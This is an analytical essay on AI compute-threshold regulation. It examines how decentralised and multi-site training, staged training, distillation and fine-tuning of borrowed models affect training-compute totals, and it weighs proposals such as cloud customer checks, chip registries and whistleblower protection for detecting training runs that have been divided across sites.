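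That result depends on careful engineering. In a separate test with two generations of Google's chips, the central program went ahead as soon as a single learner was ready. Average scores fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text and from 37.6 to 25.7 on images. Adding the short wait for other learners raised them to 55.3 and 37.0.

The method can also use sites that are free for only part of the run. In one experiment, the team started with four learners and added up to twelve more at intervals, which cut the training time by 38% without changing the total number of operations.

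*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four separate regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. This is good evidence that one company can do low-communication training between its own data centres without building special fibre, though the model was small by 2026 standards.

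### Slower training and worse models

Training across distant sites can leave chips idle while data travels, or produce a worse model than a single site would with the same number of operations. Idle time adds to chip time but not to training compute, since an idle chip performs no operations. The obvious way to recover lost quality is to train for longer, which can bring a developer closer to a compute threshold.

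Charles and colleagues provide the most careful measurements of lost quality. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter and an exchange every 30 steps, and tuned the settings separately for each method. They then extrapolated from these results to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the change in loss (prediction error on text the model hasn't seen) compared with ordinary data parallelism, so positive numbers mean a worse model.

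| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and mostly shrinks as the model gets larger. With two copies, the larger models were slightly better than models trained the ordinary way. This is partly because DiLoCo's outer update helps even with a single copy, which beat ordinary training at every size. Comparing several copies with ordinary training therefore slightly understates how much splitting the training worsens the model.

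A small reduction in loss can take a lot of compute. In the study's fitted curve for ordinary training, loss falls very slowly as models grow, and doubling both parameters and tokens takes four times the compute. By that curve, offsetting the 0.3% penalty from using four copies at 10 billion parameters would take about 6% more training compute. Offsetting the 1.1% penalty from using eight copies at 2.4 billion would take about 25% more.

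Epoch AI reads the same study less favourably and estimates that going from one copy to eight wastes about a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much. Extending that trend to 10,000 participants gives a factor of six. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, which seems right because the experiments stopped at eight copies. It still suggests that splitting a run across a few large sites wastes much less compute than splitting it across thousands of small ones.

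Suppose a developer wants a model as good as one trained at a single site with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If dividing the run among eight sites takes 25% more compute, the total becomes 1.125 × 10^26 FLOP, so dividing the run pushes the developer over the American threshold. The penalty may be far smaller than 25% for a frontier model, but nobody has published a controlled comparison near that scale. The developer could also avoid the quality penalty entirely by paying for fast links and using ordinary data parallelism.

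Both costs affect, in different ways, how many chips a developer needs and therefore how much it would pay under a per-chip tax.

### Training over the internet

INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect completed in 2024, was the early landmark for decentralised training at scale. The 10-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, using up to 112 H100s at 14 locations. The organisers chose who could take part. The sites used DiLoCo with H = 100 and reduced each number they sent to 8 bits. At its peak, the network alternated between about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of exchanging data, so the chips were idle about 18% of the time.

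*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that let strangers join. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At least 70 participants took part at some point, and an average of about 17 contributed to each round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so the network was made up of small professional installations, not home computers. In March 2026 the team called it the largest run of its kind to date.

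A blockchain system paid participants for useful work. In each round, a validator program applied some of the submitted updates to the model and measured whether they improved its predictions. It also checked whether participants had trained on their assigned data, which made it harder to earn money by copying others' work. People who knowingly join a project like this fit New York's phrase "group of persons acting in concert" much better than three companies that happen to build on one another's models.

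The run used SparseLoCo, a relative of DiLoCo that sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values in the pseudo-gradient. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and keeps the rest for later rounds. This makes the update about 146 times smaller. In each round, participants computed for 20 minutes and exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

The team says this worked with upload speeds of 110 megabits per second and download speeds of 500, but those speeds seem too low. Even after compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits, which would take more than two minutes to upload. Downloading the updates of 16 other participants would take another eight minutes. The reported 70 seconds would make sense if the speeds were about eight times higher, perhaps because the figures are in megabytes or apply to each chip. The download speed would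 then be about 4 gigabits per second, similar to the links between Google's four regions and much faster than most home connections.

Covenant-72B's results are respectable next to those of older models of similar size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.1, compared with 65.5 for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, and 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. K2 and Llama 2 were trained in ordinary data centres, on 1.4 trillion and 2 trillion tokens respectively. Covenant-72B did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, scoring 80.6 against 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for Llama 2. After further training for conversation, it scored 63.9 on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0 for K2.

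Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled. The models differ in training data and recipe, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Better data could easily hide a loss of quality equivalent to 10% or 20% of the compute, so we can't use the scores to measure how much quality was lost by training across distant sites. The scores do show that a decentralised run can produce a useful model with 72 billion parameters, far larger than any that Charles and colleagues tested.

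A test of another method, DiLoCoX, used a larger model of 107 billion parameters. According to 0G, a company that promotes decentralised AI, DiLoCoX ran 357 times faster than ordinary data parallelism but had a 7.7% higher loss. The test lasted only 4,000 steps and simulated a slow connection, so it showed that the software works at this size but didn't produce a competitive model.

DiLoCo-style methods require each participant to hold the whole model, and a 72-billion-parameter model is too large to train on a home computer. Pluralis Research instead splits the model's layers among participants. The participants then have to exchange intermediate results throughout each training step, and Pluralis compresses these results by up to 100 times. Epoch AI reports that the company has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

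Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Most of the work is generating attempts at a task, and a distant computer can do this with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only text. The INTELLECT-2 run improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way, with more than 800 nodes generating attempts. Generating them took four times as much compute as the training itself. If developers devote more of their compute to reinforcement learning, a larger part of a frontier run will be easy to divide.

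### How far internet training is from the frontier

The runs differ enormously in size. The table uses the rule of thumb for Covenant-72B and Epoch AI's figures for the others.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 1/170 | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/21 | 1/210 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 times | 5 times |
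| 10-gigawatt design | 5 × 10^28 | 5,000 times | 500 times |

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model. The figures for Covenant-72B's training rounds imply that the run lasted about 80 days. By Epoch AI's estimate, Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could perform the same number of operations in under half an hour. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month.

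A training run at the Covenant network's pace would take more than four years to reach the European threshold and about 46 years to reach the American one. The network would have to be about 90 times larger to perform 10^26 FLOP in six months.

However, Epoch AI found that the compute used by the largest decentralised projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will within the decade, because organisers would have to gather a huge amount of hardware.

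Two older projects suggest how much computing power a decentralised training run might gather. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses equipment worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of the same value could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Neither network could simply switch to training a model. Bitcoin machines, for example, can't do AI arithmetic, so the comparison mainly shows how much money a decentralised project can attract.

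Decentralised runs could reach the legal thresholds without catching up with the frontier, because the thresholds don't rise as the frontier advances. If their compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, they would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in early 2027 and the American threshold of 10^26 around the end of that year. That pace may be too optimistic, since Covenant-72B used only eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier, which is closer to fivefold growth a year. At that rate, decentralised runs would reach the European threshold in early 2028 and the American one in mid-2029.

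Even then, the large developers that the thresholds mainly target would have little reason to train over the ordinary internet. They can afford their own data centres and fast links between them, which would give them a better model for the same computation. Epoch AI expects training over the internet to remain the work of smaller companies that specialise in it.

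## Can regulators catch a run that has been divided?

Under the current laws, a developer that divides a run among four sites has the same duties as if it had trained at one, because the duties depend on the model's total training compute. Dividing the run helps the developer only if the regulator never learns that the four sites worked on the same model, and in that case the developer is evading the law.

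The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 applied to each data centre separately, so a developer could have stayed below it by using several smaller data centres, without hiding anything. Better wording would fix that drafting fault, but regulators would still need evidence to find a hidden run.

Anyone who hides a training run must also hide where the model came from. If a company began selling a leading model without having declared a large run, its rivals, customers and regulators would want to know how it trained the model. The duties in current laws are light enough that few companies would take that risk to avoid them. Hiding a run makes more sense for someone who plans to keep the model private, or under a much stricter law that bans runs above a certain size.

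### How serious the problem looks

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later joined the White House's science and technology office, was pessimistic about catching divided runs in a 2024 essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. His main example was customer checks at data centres. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a data centre to identify a customer only if they rented enough computing to train a covered model, and the US Commerce Department was considering a similar rule. Ball argued that anyone who wanted to avoid such a check would know from the threshold to stay below it at each facility. He wasn't very worried about OpenAI or its main competitors doing this, but he asked what would happen if some other actor did.

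Ball thought a frontier run on volunteers' own devices was unlikely, and he didn't know whether one run could span data centres with different owners or different types of chip. Developers have since done both at modest scale. Strangers trained Covenant-72B together, and Google has mixed two generations of its own chips in one run.

Ball's objection is a good one against checks on individual facilities. It doesn't show that a 10^26 threshold for models fails, because dividing a run among facilities doesn't change the total compute used to train the model. His wider argument against thresholds, that cheaper chips and better algorithms soon make any number out of date, doesn't depend on whether developers split their runs.

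Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer in 2025 that fears about divided runs were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even one spread over several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. According to the article, each site would still be too big to keep secret, and connecting the sites would take large, visible fibre projects.

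The argument about ownership has held up well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also finds that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. The argument about cables is now weaker, because Google's four-region run needed no specially built fibre. Transformer itself warned that reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between chips, could remove some of the clues that regulators rely on.

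Barnett also cautions that a government that can account for nearly all chips may still have lost track of enough for one large run. Suppose there are 10 million H100s worldwide and regulators can locate 99% of them. The missing 1% is 100,000 chips, about six times the 16,000 that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months. Someone would still have to gather the missing chips under one project, which is much harder than losing track of them.

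Kryś, Sharma and Egan, in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, concentrate on rented chips. They use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run among several cloud providers to avoid oversight, and they think low-communication training has made this significantly more feasible. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They also argue that computation still matters, because the new methods change how developers connect their chips but don't reduce how much computing a frontier model needs.

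The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has the most demanding standard of the four because its treaty would have to stop runs that a hostile government might be helping to hide. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI's governance team accepts that its draft treaty left a gap for distributed training, and argues that a changed definition and several kinds of detection would make secret runs very unlikely to succeed.

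These positions conflict less than they seem to. Heim and Pilz were mostly considering companies that buy or rent chips in an open market, where a short list of owners helps regulators a great deal. Ball and MIRI were considering people who would make an effort to stay off that list.

### Customer checks and shared records

Cloud companies already have to record which chips customers rent and for how long in order to bill them, and most also monitor network traffic and power. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that such records are probably enough to estimate how much computation a job used and whether it was large-scale training, without opening the customer's code or data. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software has recognised AI training from similar records with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody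 has systematically tested the software on customers who are trying to mislead it, and accuracy falls when each provider sees only part of a run.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turn these records into a procedure. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each one verifies its customers' identities, and that all of them report large jobs to a shared body, using codes in place of names. The procedure then works roughly as follows:

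1. The provider compares each job with three limits, which are its total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the network between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training.
2. The shared body gathers each customer's flagged jobs. It adds together jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran side by side while exchanging a lot of data.
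3. If the combined total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to finish a frontier run within about three years, somebody inspects the customer's work.

The three-year limit is there because a slower run would produce a model that was out of date before it was finished.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest that providers start flagging jobs at 10^24. Suppose a customer performs 4 × 10^25 operations with each of three providers. No provider sees a run above the legal threshold, but each sees a job 40 times the flagging level, and the shared body sees a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Having few providers makes detection much easier, because if there are fewer than ten, at least one would have to handle more than a tenth of the run. A customer who adds misleading activity to a job still has to perform the computation that training needs.

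The procedure adds up one customer's jobs, so it depends on accurate identity checks. A provider would have to find out who ultimately owns and controls a customer, as banks do, and Ansari notes that proposals for cloud checks include this requirement. Even perfect checks wouldn't connect unrelated companies that take turns training the same model.

Parallel jobs raise a different difficulty because the data they exchange may not look suspicious. Seferis and Fist treat data leaving a training job as a warning sign because normal training stays inside one cluster, but the largest developers now routinely train across multiple sites. Low-communication methods also reduce the amount of data sent. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, each site would send about 8 terabytes a day. A provider would have a record of this, but a busy video service might send as much. Kryś, Sharma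 and Egan think a determined developer could probably disguise the traffic pattern as well.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their procedure fails if the parts of a run can train with almost no communication. They considered this unlikely, partly because the low-communication experiments they cite used models of at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B is 72 times that size, though still far from frontier scale. Detection still seems "likely feasible" for a frontier run on rented chips, though less certain than the paper's title suggests.

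False alarms could be more common than Seferis and Fist expect. They think the extra inspections are tolerable because so few companies can afford frontier training, but the speed limit would also catch many companies that can't. Finishing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, which is one hundredth of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a customer could rent that much computing power for about $2,000 an hour. A firm that ran a large simulation for a day could therefore face an inspection, unless the rule also set a minimum total number of operations.

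Most of these measures are still proposals. Executive Order 14110 required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models, but that duty ended with the order. SB 1047 never took effect, and apparently neither did the Commerce Department's proposal. Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them.

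The effect on ordinary users would depend on where the checks begin. If they began at 10^24 operations, or about $1.4 million of rented chip time, a student or a small business would never notice them. Checking every customer would close the gap that Ball identified, but he rightly calls that a massive burden. Adding up medium-sized jobs across providers is a better answer, though it would require a shared body to hold commercially sensitive information about how much computing each customer does.

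Some of the most important developers aren't cloud customers, because they own their data centres or have an exclusive partner. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to computing that a company supplies to itself. But the company would then be reporting on its own training, so the regulator would need outside evidence to check those reports.

### Counting memory as well as speed

MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s. It defines a cluster as a set of chips that are in one place, have network links totalling more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over any network. The limit is about 6,000 times lower than the cluster limit in Executive Order 14110. A single site of that size would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, so the rule only makes sense as a guard against many small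 sites acting together.

The words about working together already made it illegal to train one model across unregistered sites, but MIRI worried about proving it. An inspector who found one small site, lawful on its own, might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger network. The 25-gigabit figure was supposed to help, because links inside AI clusters are faster than that and almost all connections outside data centres are slower. But low-communication training makes slower links more useful than the drafters had assumed.

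Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that recent methods could allow frontier-scale training without large data centres. However, MIRI's simulations of such runs extrapolate from published experiments to sizes nobody has attempted.

MIRI responded by adding a second limit. A cluster now also needs registration if its accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips differ in how much memory they carry for their speed, so a limit on speed alone doesn't control how large a model a site can hold. Model size matters because DiLoCo and similar methods usually need a full copy of the model at every site. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier run and require five times as many sites. Both figures are rough because they come from the same simulations, but each additional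 site is another place where somebody could discover the network.

No country has adopted this treaty, and its definition would be a heavy burden outside the emergency MIRI has in mind. Home users would not have to register their machines. But Hyperdimensional estimates that most universities have up to a few hundred AI chips, so many would have to register machines they use for ordinary research. If the memory limit proved too weak, governments could lower the size threshold for registration, which Barnett says would make the tracking harder and more intrusive.

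A national law could adopt the useful parts without the low limit. If Executive Order 14110 had counted all the chips a company used together on one job, wherever they were, a company with several medium-sized sites would have had to report them. That change would add no burden for small users.

### Registries, insiders and inspectors

A chip registry would record who owns each accelerator and where it is. Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than old ones, because a handful of factories make nearly all new chips. Chips already in use have changed owners and moved between countries, and smuggled chips may have left no formal records. A registry started today would be least complete at first, and its gaps would close only as the older chips wore out or became too slow to matter.

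Registries of this kind appear in Ansari's survey only as part of international proposals, which were still at a conceptual or early stage in April 2026. A registry limited to data-centre accelerators would hardly affect the public, though companies that resell or lease used servers would have to report each transfer. A tax authority that charged a per-chip tax would collect much of the same information about first buyers, but neither its records nor the registry would show what the chips were used to train.

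Chips that count their own operations could fill that gap. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. There are no working prototypes that governments could rely on, so the chips are unlikely to help enforce current laws.

People are a more immediate source of evidence. MIRI argues that a secret network of small sites would depend on visiting technicians for installation and repairs, and that no organiser could be sure all of them would stay silent. Its proposed treaty would reward and protect researchers who came forward. A large company that used a few of its own data centres would involve fewer outsiders, but the engineers who ran the training would know its full size. They are the most valuable witnesses, since a technician at one site may not know what the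 other sites are doing.

Whistleblower protection is also the remedy best established in existing law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds it in most of them, though not in New York's RAISE Act. It places almost no burden on ordinary users. New York could add it without changing its compute threshold, and that would probably do more to expose a hidden run than revising the definitions again.

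Inspections can confirm suspicions raised by an insider or by records. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or when they suspected a particular operation. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 cover only large developers already above the compute threshold, and they won't find a company that hasn't declared its model.

Inspectors also need some idea of where to look. Electricity records can help them find large sites, but Ansari notes that they can't tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone, and that no published study has measured how often a test based on power use would be wrong. Random visits to data centres would put inspectors near machines that hold other customers' data, so a domestic law would need to limit what they could examine. States may refuse all access to military sites.

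### Rules for the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose an alternative that avoids the question of what counts as one training run. A company's duties would depend on how much it spends. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

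Under such a rule, neither the number of sites nor each model's compute total matters, so regulators avoid the arguments about failed runs, synthetic data and merged weights. The duties could also address dangers that no model threshold covers, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm or a system built from many small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulators who expect companies to stop just below a compute threshold may respond with audits that take up both sides' time without improving safety.

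A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Banking regulators look for common control, labour law can treat several firms as one integrated enterprise, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. So few companies work at the frontier that several new subsidiaries, each spending $900 million, would be obvious. This reply is convincing, at least for corporate groups.

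*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that thresholds based on a company's properties may catch huge firms in other industries that are only trying AI out, because total revenue and staff numbers don't separate AI from the rest of the business. The billion-dollar rule largely avoids this by counting only AI spending, but someone then has to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as AI research. The report also says that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify training compute from outside the company, an advantage that spending lacks.

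No law in this comparison regulates companies based on spending alone. New York's heavier duties for high-revenue developers come closest, but they apply only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. A rule based only on spending would put little burden on start-ups and universities, which would fall far below a $1 billion threshold, and regulators could concentrate on perhaps five to ten American firms.

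That narrow focus would leave out some developers that a compute threshold covers. Renting chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so a newcomer could complete one, pay its staff and still spend much less than $1 billion in the year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for that case. A spending rule would also miss companies A, B and C, which each trained one stage of the same model, unless one of them was very large.

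## How far can staged training and other people's models replace one large run?

A chain like that of companies A, B and C matters only if a developer that builds on an existing model can get roughly the result of one large run while doing much less computation itself. Some methods reduce the total number of operations, while others leave the total unchanged, with part of it relabeled or counted as another company's.

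### Training in stages

In continued pretraining, a developer trains a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) on more data. Under the 6 × N × D rule, two stages with D₁ and D₂ tokens take as many operations as one run with D₁ + D₂ tokens.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI built its Kimi K2.5 model this way. According to *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), Moonshot first trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text, then continued with about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters but switches on only 32 billion for each token. Each stage therefore took about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the two together took 5.8 × 10^24. A single run on 30 trillion tokens would have taken 5.8 × 10^24 as well. (This is a rough figure. It leaves out reinforcement learning, and it slightly overstates the second stage, because Moonshot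 spent part of that stage training only the component that reads images.)

Training in stages saves a company money if it would otherwise start again for every new version. If Moonshot had trained K2.5 from scratch on all 30 trillion tokens, it would have used 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP on K2 and K2.5 together. Reusing K2 kept the total to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. But the training compute counted for K2.5 itself is the same either way, because it includes both stages.

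The order of the stages can also affect quality. Moonshot compared several ways of adding images to the training data while keeping the number of tokens fixed. With 10% images from the beginning, the test model scored 65.7 at reading text in pictures and 45.5 on general knowledge. When Moonshot held the images back until the last fifth of training and then made them half of the data, the scores were 61.5 and 43.1. A developer who cut a run into stages that each taught something different might lose quality in the same way, and would have to train for longer to make up for it.

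### Growing and merging models

A developer can save operations by training a small model, enlarging it (for example, by copying some of its layers), and then continuing to train it. The early tokens pass through fewer parameters, so they take fewer operations to process.

Suppose a developer wants a model of 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, which normally takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It could train a 25-billion-parameter model on the first 5 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, then enlarge it to 100 billion parameters and train it on the other 5 trillion, using 3 × 10^24. The total is 3.75 × 10^24, a saving of almost 40%. This assumes that the enlarged model ends up as good as one that was full-size throughout, which the calculation doesn't establish. If it does, enlarging a model partway through is like any other improvement in training methods, and the lower total doesn't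 understate the compute needed.

Borrowing the small model from another company would cut the developer's own compute by only a fifth, from 3.75 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because most of the compute is used after the model has grown.

Merging three models of 100 billion parameters by averaging their weights takes about 3 × 10^11 operations, which an H100 could in principle do in less than a millisecond. All the knowledge in the merged model came from the three earlier runs, so merging does not reduce the work needed to produce that knowledge.

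A developer also cannot train three small models and average them into a big one. Averaging generally works only when the models have the same layout and began from the same weights, because models with different random starting points store similar knowledge in different places. Even with a common start, merging amounts to DiLoCo with a single exchange at the end, so the copies can drift apart throughout the run. Charles and colleagues measured losses of quality even when the copies exchanged updates every 30 steps. Merging seems better suited to combining specialised versions of one base model than to replacing the run that made the base.

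### Starting from somebody else's model

When a developer fine-tunes a released model, the original company has already done most of the computation. Suppose a firm trains Kimi K2.5 on another 100 billion tokens. That takes 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.3% of what Moonshot used to train the model. Based on the H100 figures from earlier sections, renting the chips would cost the firm about $27,000, compared with about $8 million for the base model.

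The borrower also benefits from the original developer's experiments, which neither total includes. According to media reports summarised by Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for training runs and serving customers. Moonshot presumably ran many experiments too, and the borrower doesn't have to repeat the ones that failed.

Distillation also moves the compute spent searching for good answers from the student's training to the teacher's. In reinforcement learning, a model may have to attempt a hard task many times before it finds a good answer. If it needs 50 attempts, generating them takes 50 times as much compute as generating one. A teacher model that can already do the task can supply a good answer on the first try, so the student avoids the search.

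Training on another model's outputs can take very little compute. Suppose Kimi K2.5 generates 10 billion tokens of worked answers, and another developer trains a model of the same active size on them. Generating the answers takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training on them takes 6, for a total of 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or less than 0.05% of the compute used to train K2.5. Fortune (2026) reports a similar case, in which Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used K2.5 to generate early post-training data (data for the training that follows the large pre-training run) for its Inkling model, released on 15 July 2026.

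However, a student must already be a capable model before it can use worked answers. Training a student from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes the same 6 × N × D operations whether people or a teacher model wrote the text. Distillation saves a lot of compute when the student can be smaller, needs fewer tokens, or already exists.

### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Composer 2 is the best-documented recent case of a company building a strong model on somebody else's. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, released it on 19 March 2026 with a launch post that did not name the underlying model. The next day Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that said Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger later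 called the omission "a miss". An estimate of Composer 2's training compute based only on the launch post would have left out the compute used to train Kimi K2.5.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes two large additions that Cursor made to K2.5's training. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. All of the model's parameters could change, so this was much more than a light adjustment.

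It made sense to do the continued pretraining first because it improved the results of the reinforcement learning. Cursor tested this on a smaller Qwen model, giving three copies different amounts of continued pretraining and then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning.

Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest was Cursor's own, according to VentureBeat. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that Composer 2.5 started from the same checkpoint, and The Decoder reports that 85% of its compute budget went to Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning.

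Cursor started from a borrowed base but added about three times the base's training compute for its first model, and between five and six times for its second. Both are far above the one-third at which the European guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider. Borrowing still saved Cursor about a quarter of the first model's total compute, and probably a good deal of time.

The shares also allow a rough estimate in FLOP. The table gives two versions because Robinson may have counted both of Moonshot's pretraining stages or only one.

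| Compute (FLOP) | If the base took 2.9 × 10^24 | If the base took 5.8 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, Cursor's part | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2, total | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's part | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5, total | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

These figures are probably too high. Reinforcement learning takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token that the model writes and then trains on, so 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would correspond to almost 70 trillion tokens of attempts. That is more than twice as many tokens as in Moonshot's two stages combined. Long attempts would explain part of the total, since Cursor trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and the 8 FLOP estimate leaves out the extra computation that long sequences require. Robinson's shares might also refer to chip time or money, which don't convert directly into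 operations.

With that caution, Composer 2 seems to be near the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American threshold of 10^26. Whether to count the base model could matter in practice, because in the lower version of the estimate, Composer 2 exceeds 10^25 only if the base is included.

Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms, also did part of the work, generating the attempts for reinforcement learning at sites in the United States and Europe. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the new weights to ordinary cloud storage and each site downloaded them, so the sites needed no direct connection to the training cluster. Because a single step changes the weights only slightly, Cursor could send just the differences, a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. This is strong commercial evidence that reinforcement learning is easy to spread across sites, but Fireworks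 did all of this work for Cursor, so the compute belongs in Cursor's total.

Cursor's earlier models give some idea of what reinforcement learning can achieve by itself. Cursor says it scaled up reinforcement learning more than 20-fold for Composer 1.5. The score on CursorBench, a test the company made from its own engineers' work, rose from 38.0 to 44.2. Composer 2 then reached 61.3 after Cursor added a continued pretraining stage and more reinforcement learning. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0, so the improvement didn't come from starting with a model that was already good at Cursor's tasks.

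### More computation for each answer

A developer can also train a model less and run it for longer each time somebody uses it. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and a user can ask for several attempts and keep the best. The computation used to answer a question does not add to the training count.

Kimi K2.5 performs about 6.4 × 10^13 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, and 100 times as many to write 100,000. Suppose the extra tokens improve its answers as much as a training run ten times as large would. The developer avoids 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training but uses an extra 6.3 × 10^15 for each question, so it breaks even after about 8 billion questions. A larger model would also use more compute per token, which would raise the break-even number. A popular chatbot could reach that number, but someone who wanted answers to a few thousand very hard questions would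 stay far below it.

So this substitute is cheapest for the kind of concentrated use that worries governments most. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on a cluster of only a few. If letting a model work longer makes it dangerous, he argues, regulators may have to monitor its use as well as its training. The concern would be smaller, he adds, if dangerous amounts of extra work require so many chips that only large, already monitored clusters can supply them, which may be the case.

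Developers can turn this extra work into a lasting improvement by training the model on its own better answers. Cursor did something similar with Composer 2.5. When the model made a specific mistake during a long attempt, such as trying to use a tool that didn't exist, the training program inserted a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then adjusted the weights so that the model would make the same predictions without the hint as it did with it. The teacher was the same model as the student and was better only because it had the hint, so distillation doesn't always need a stronger outside model.

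### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Lower training compute isn't evidence that a developer was trying to stay below a threshold. OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT until GPT-5, which very likely used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to changes in technique and to competition.

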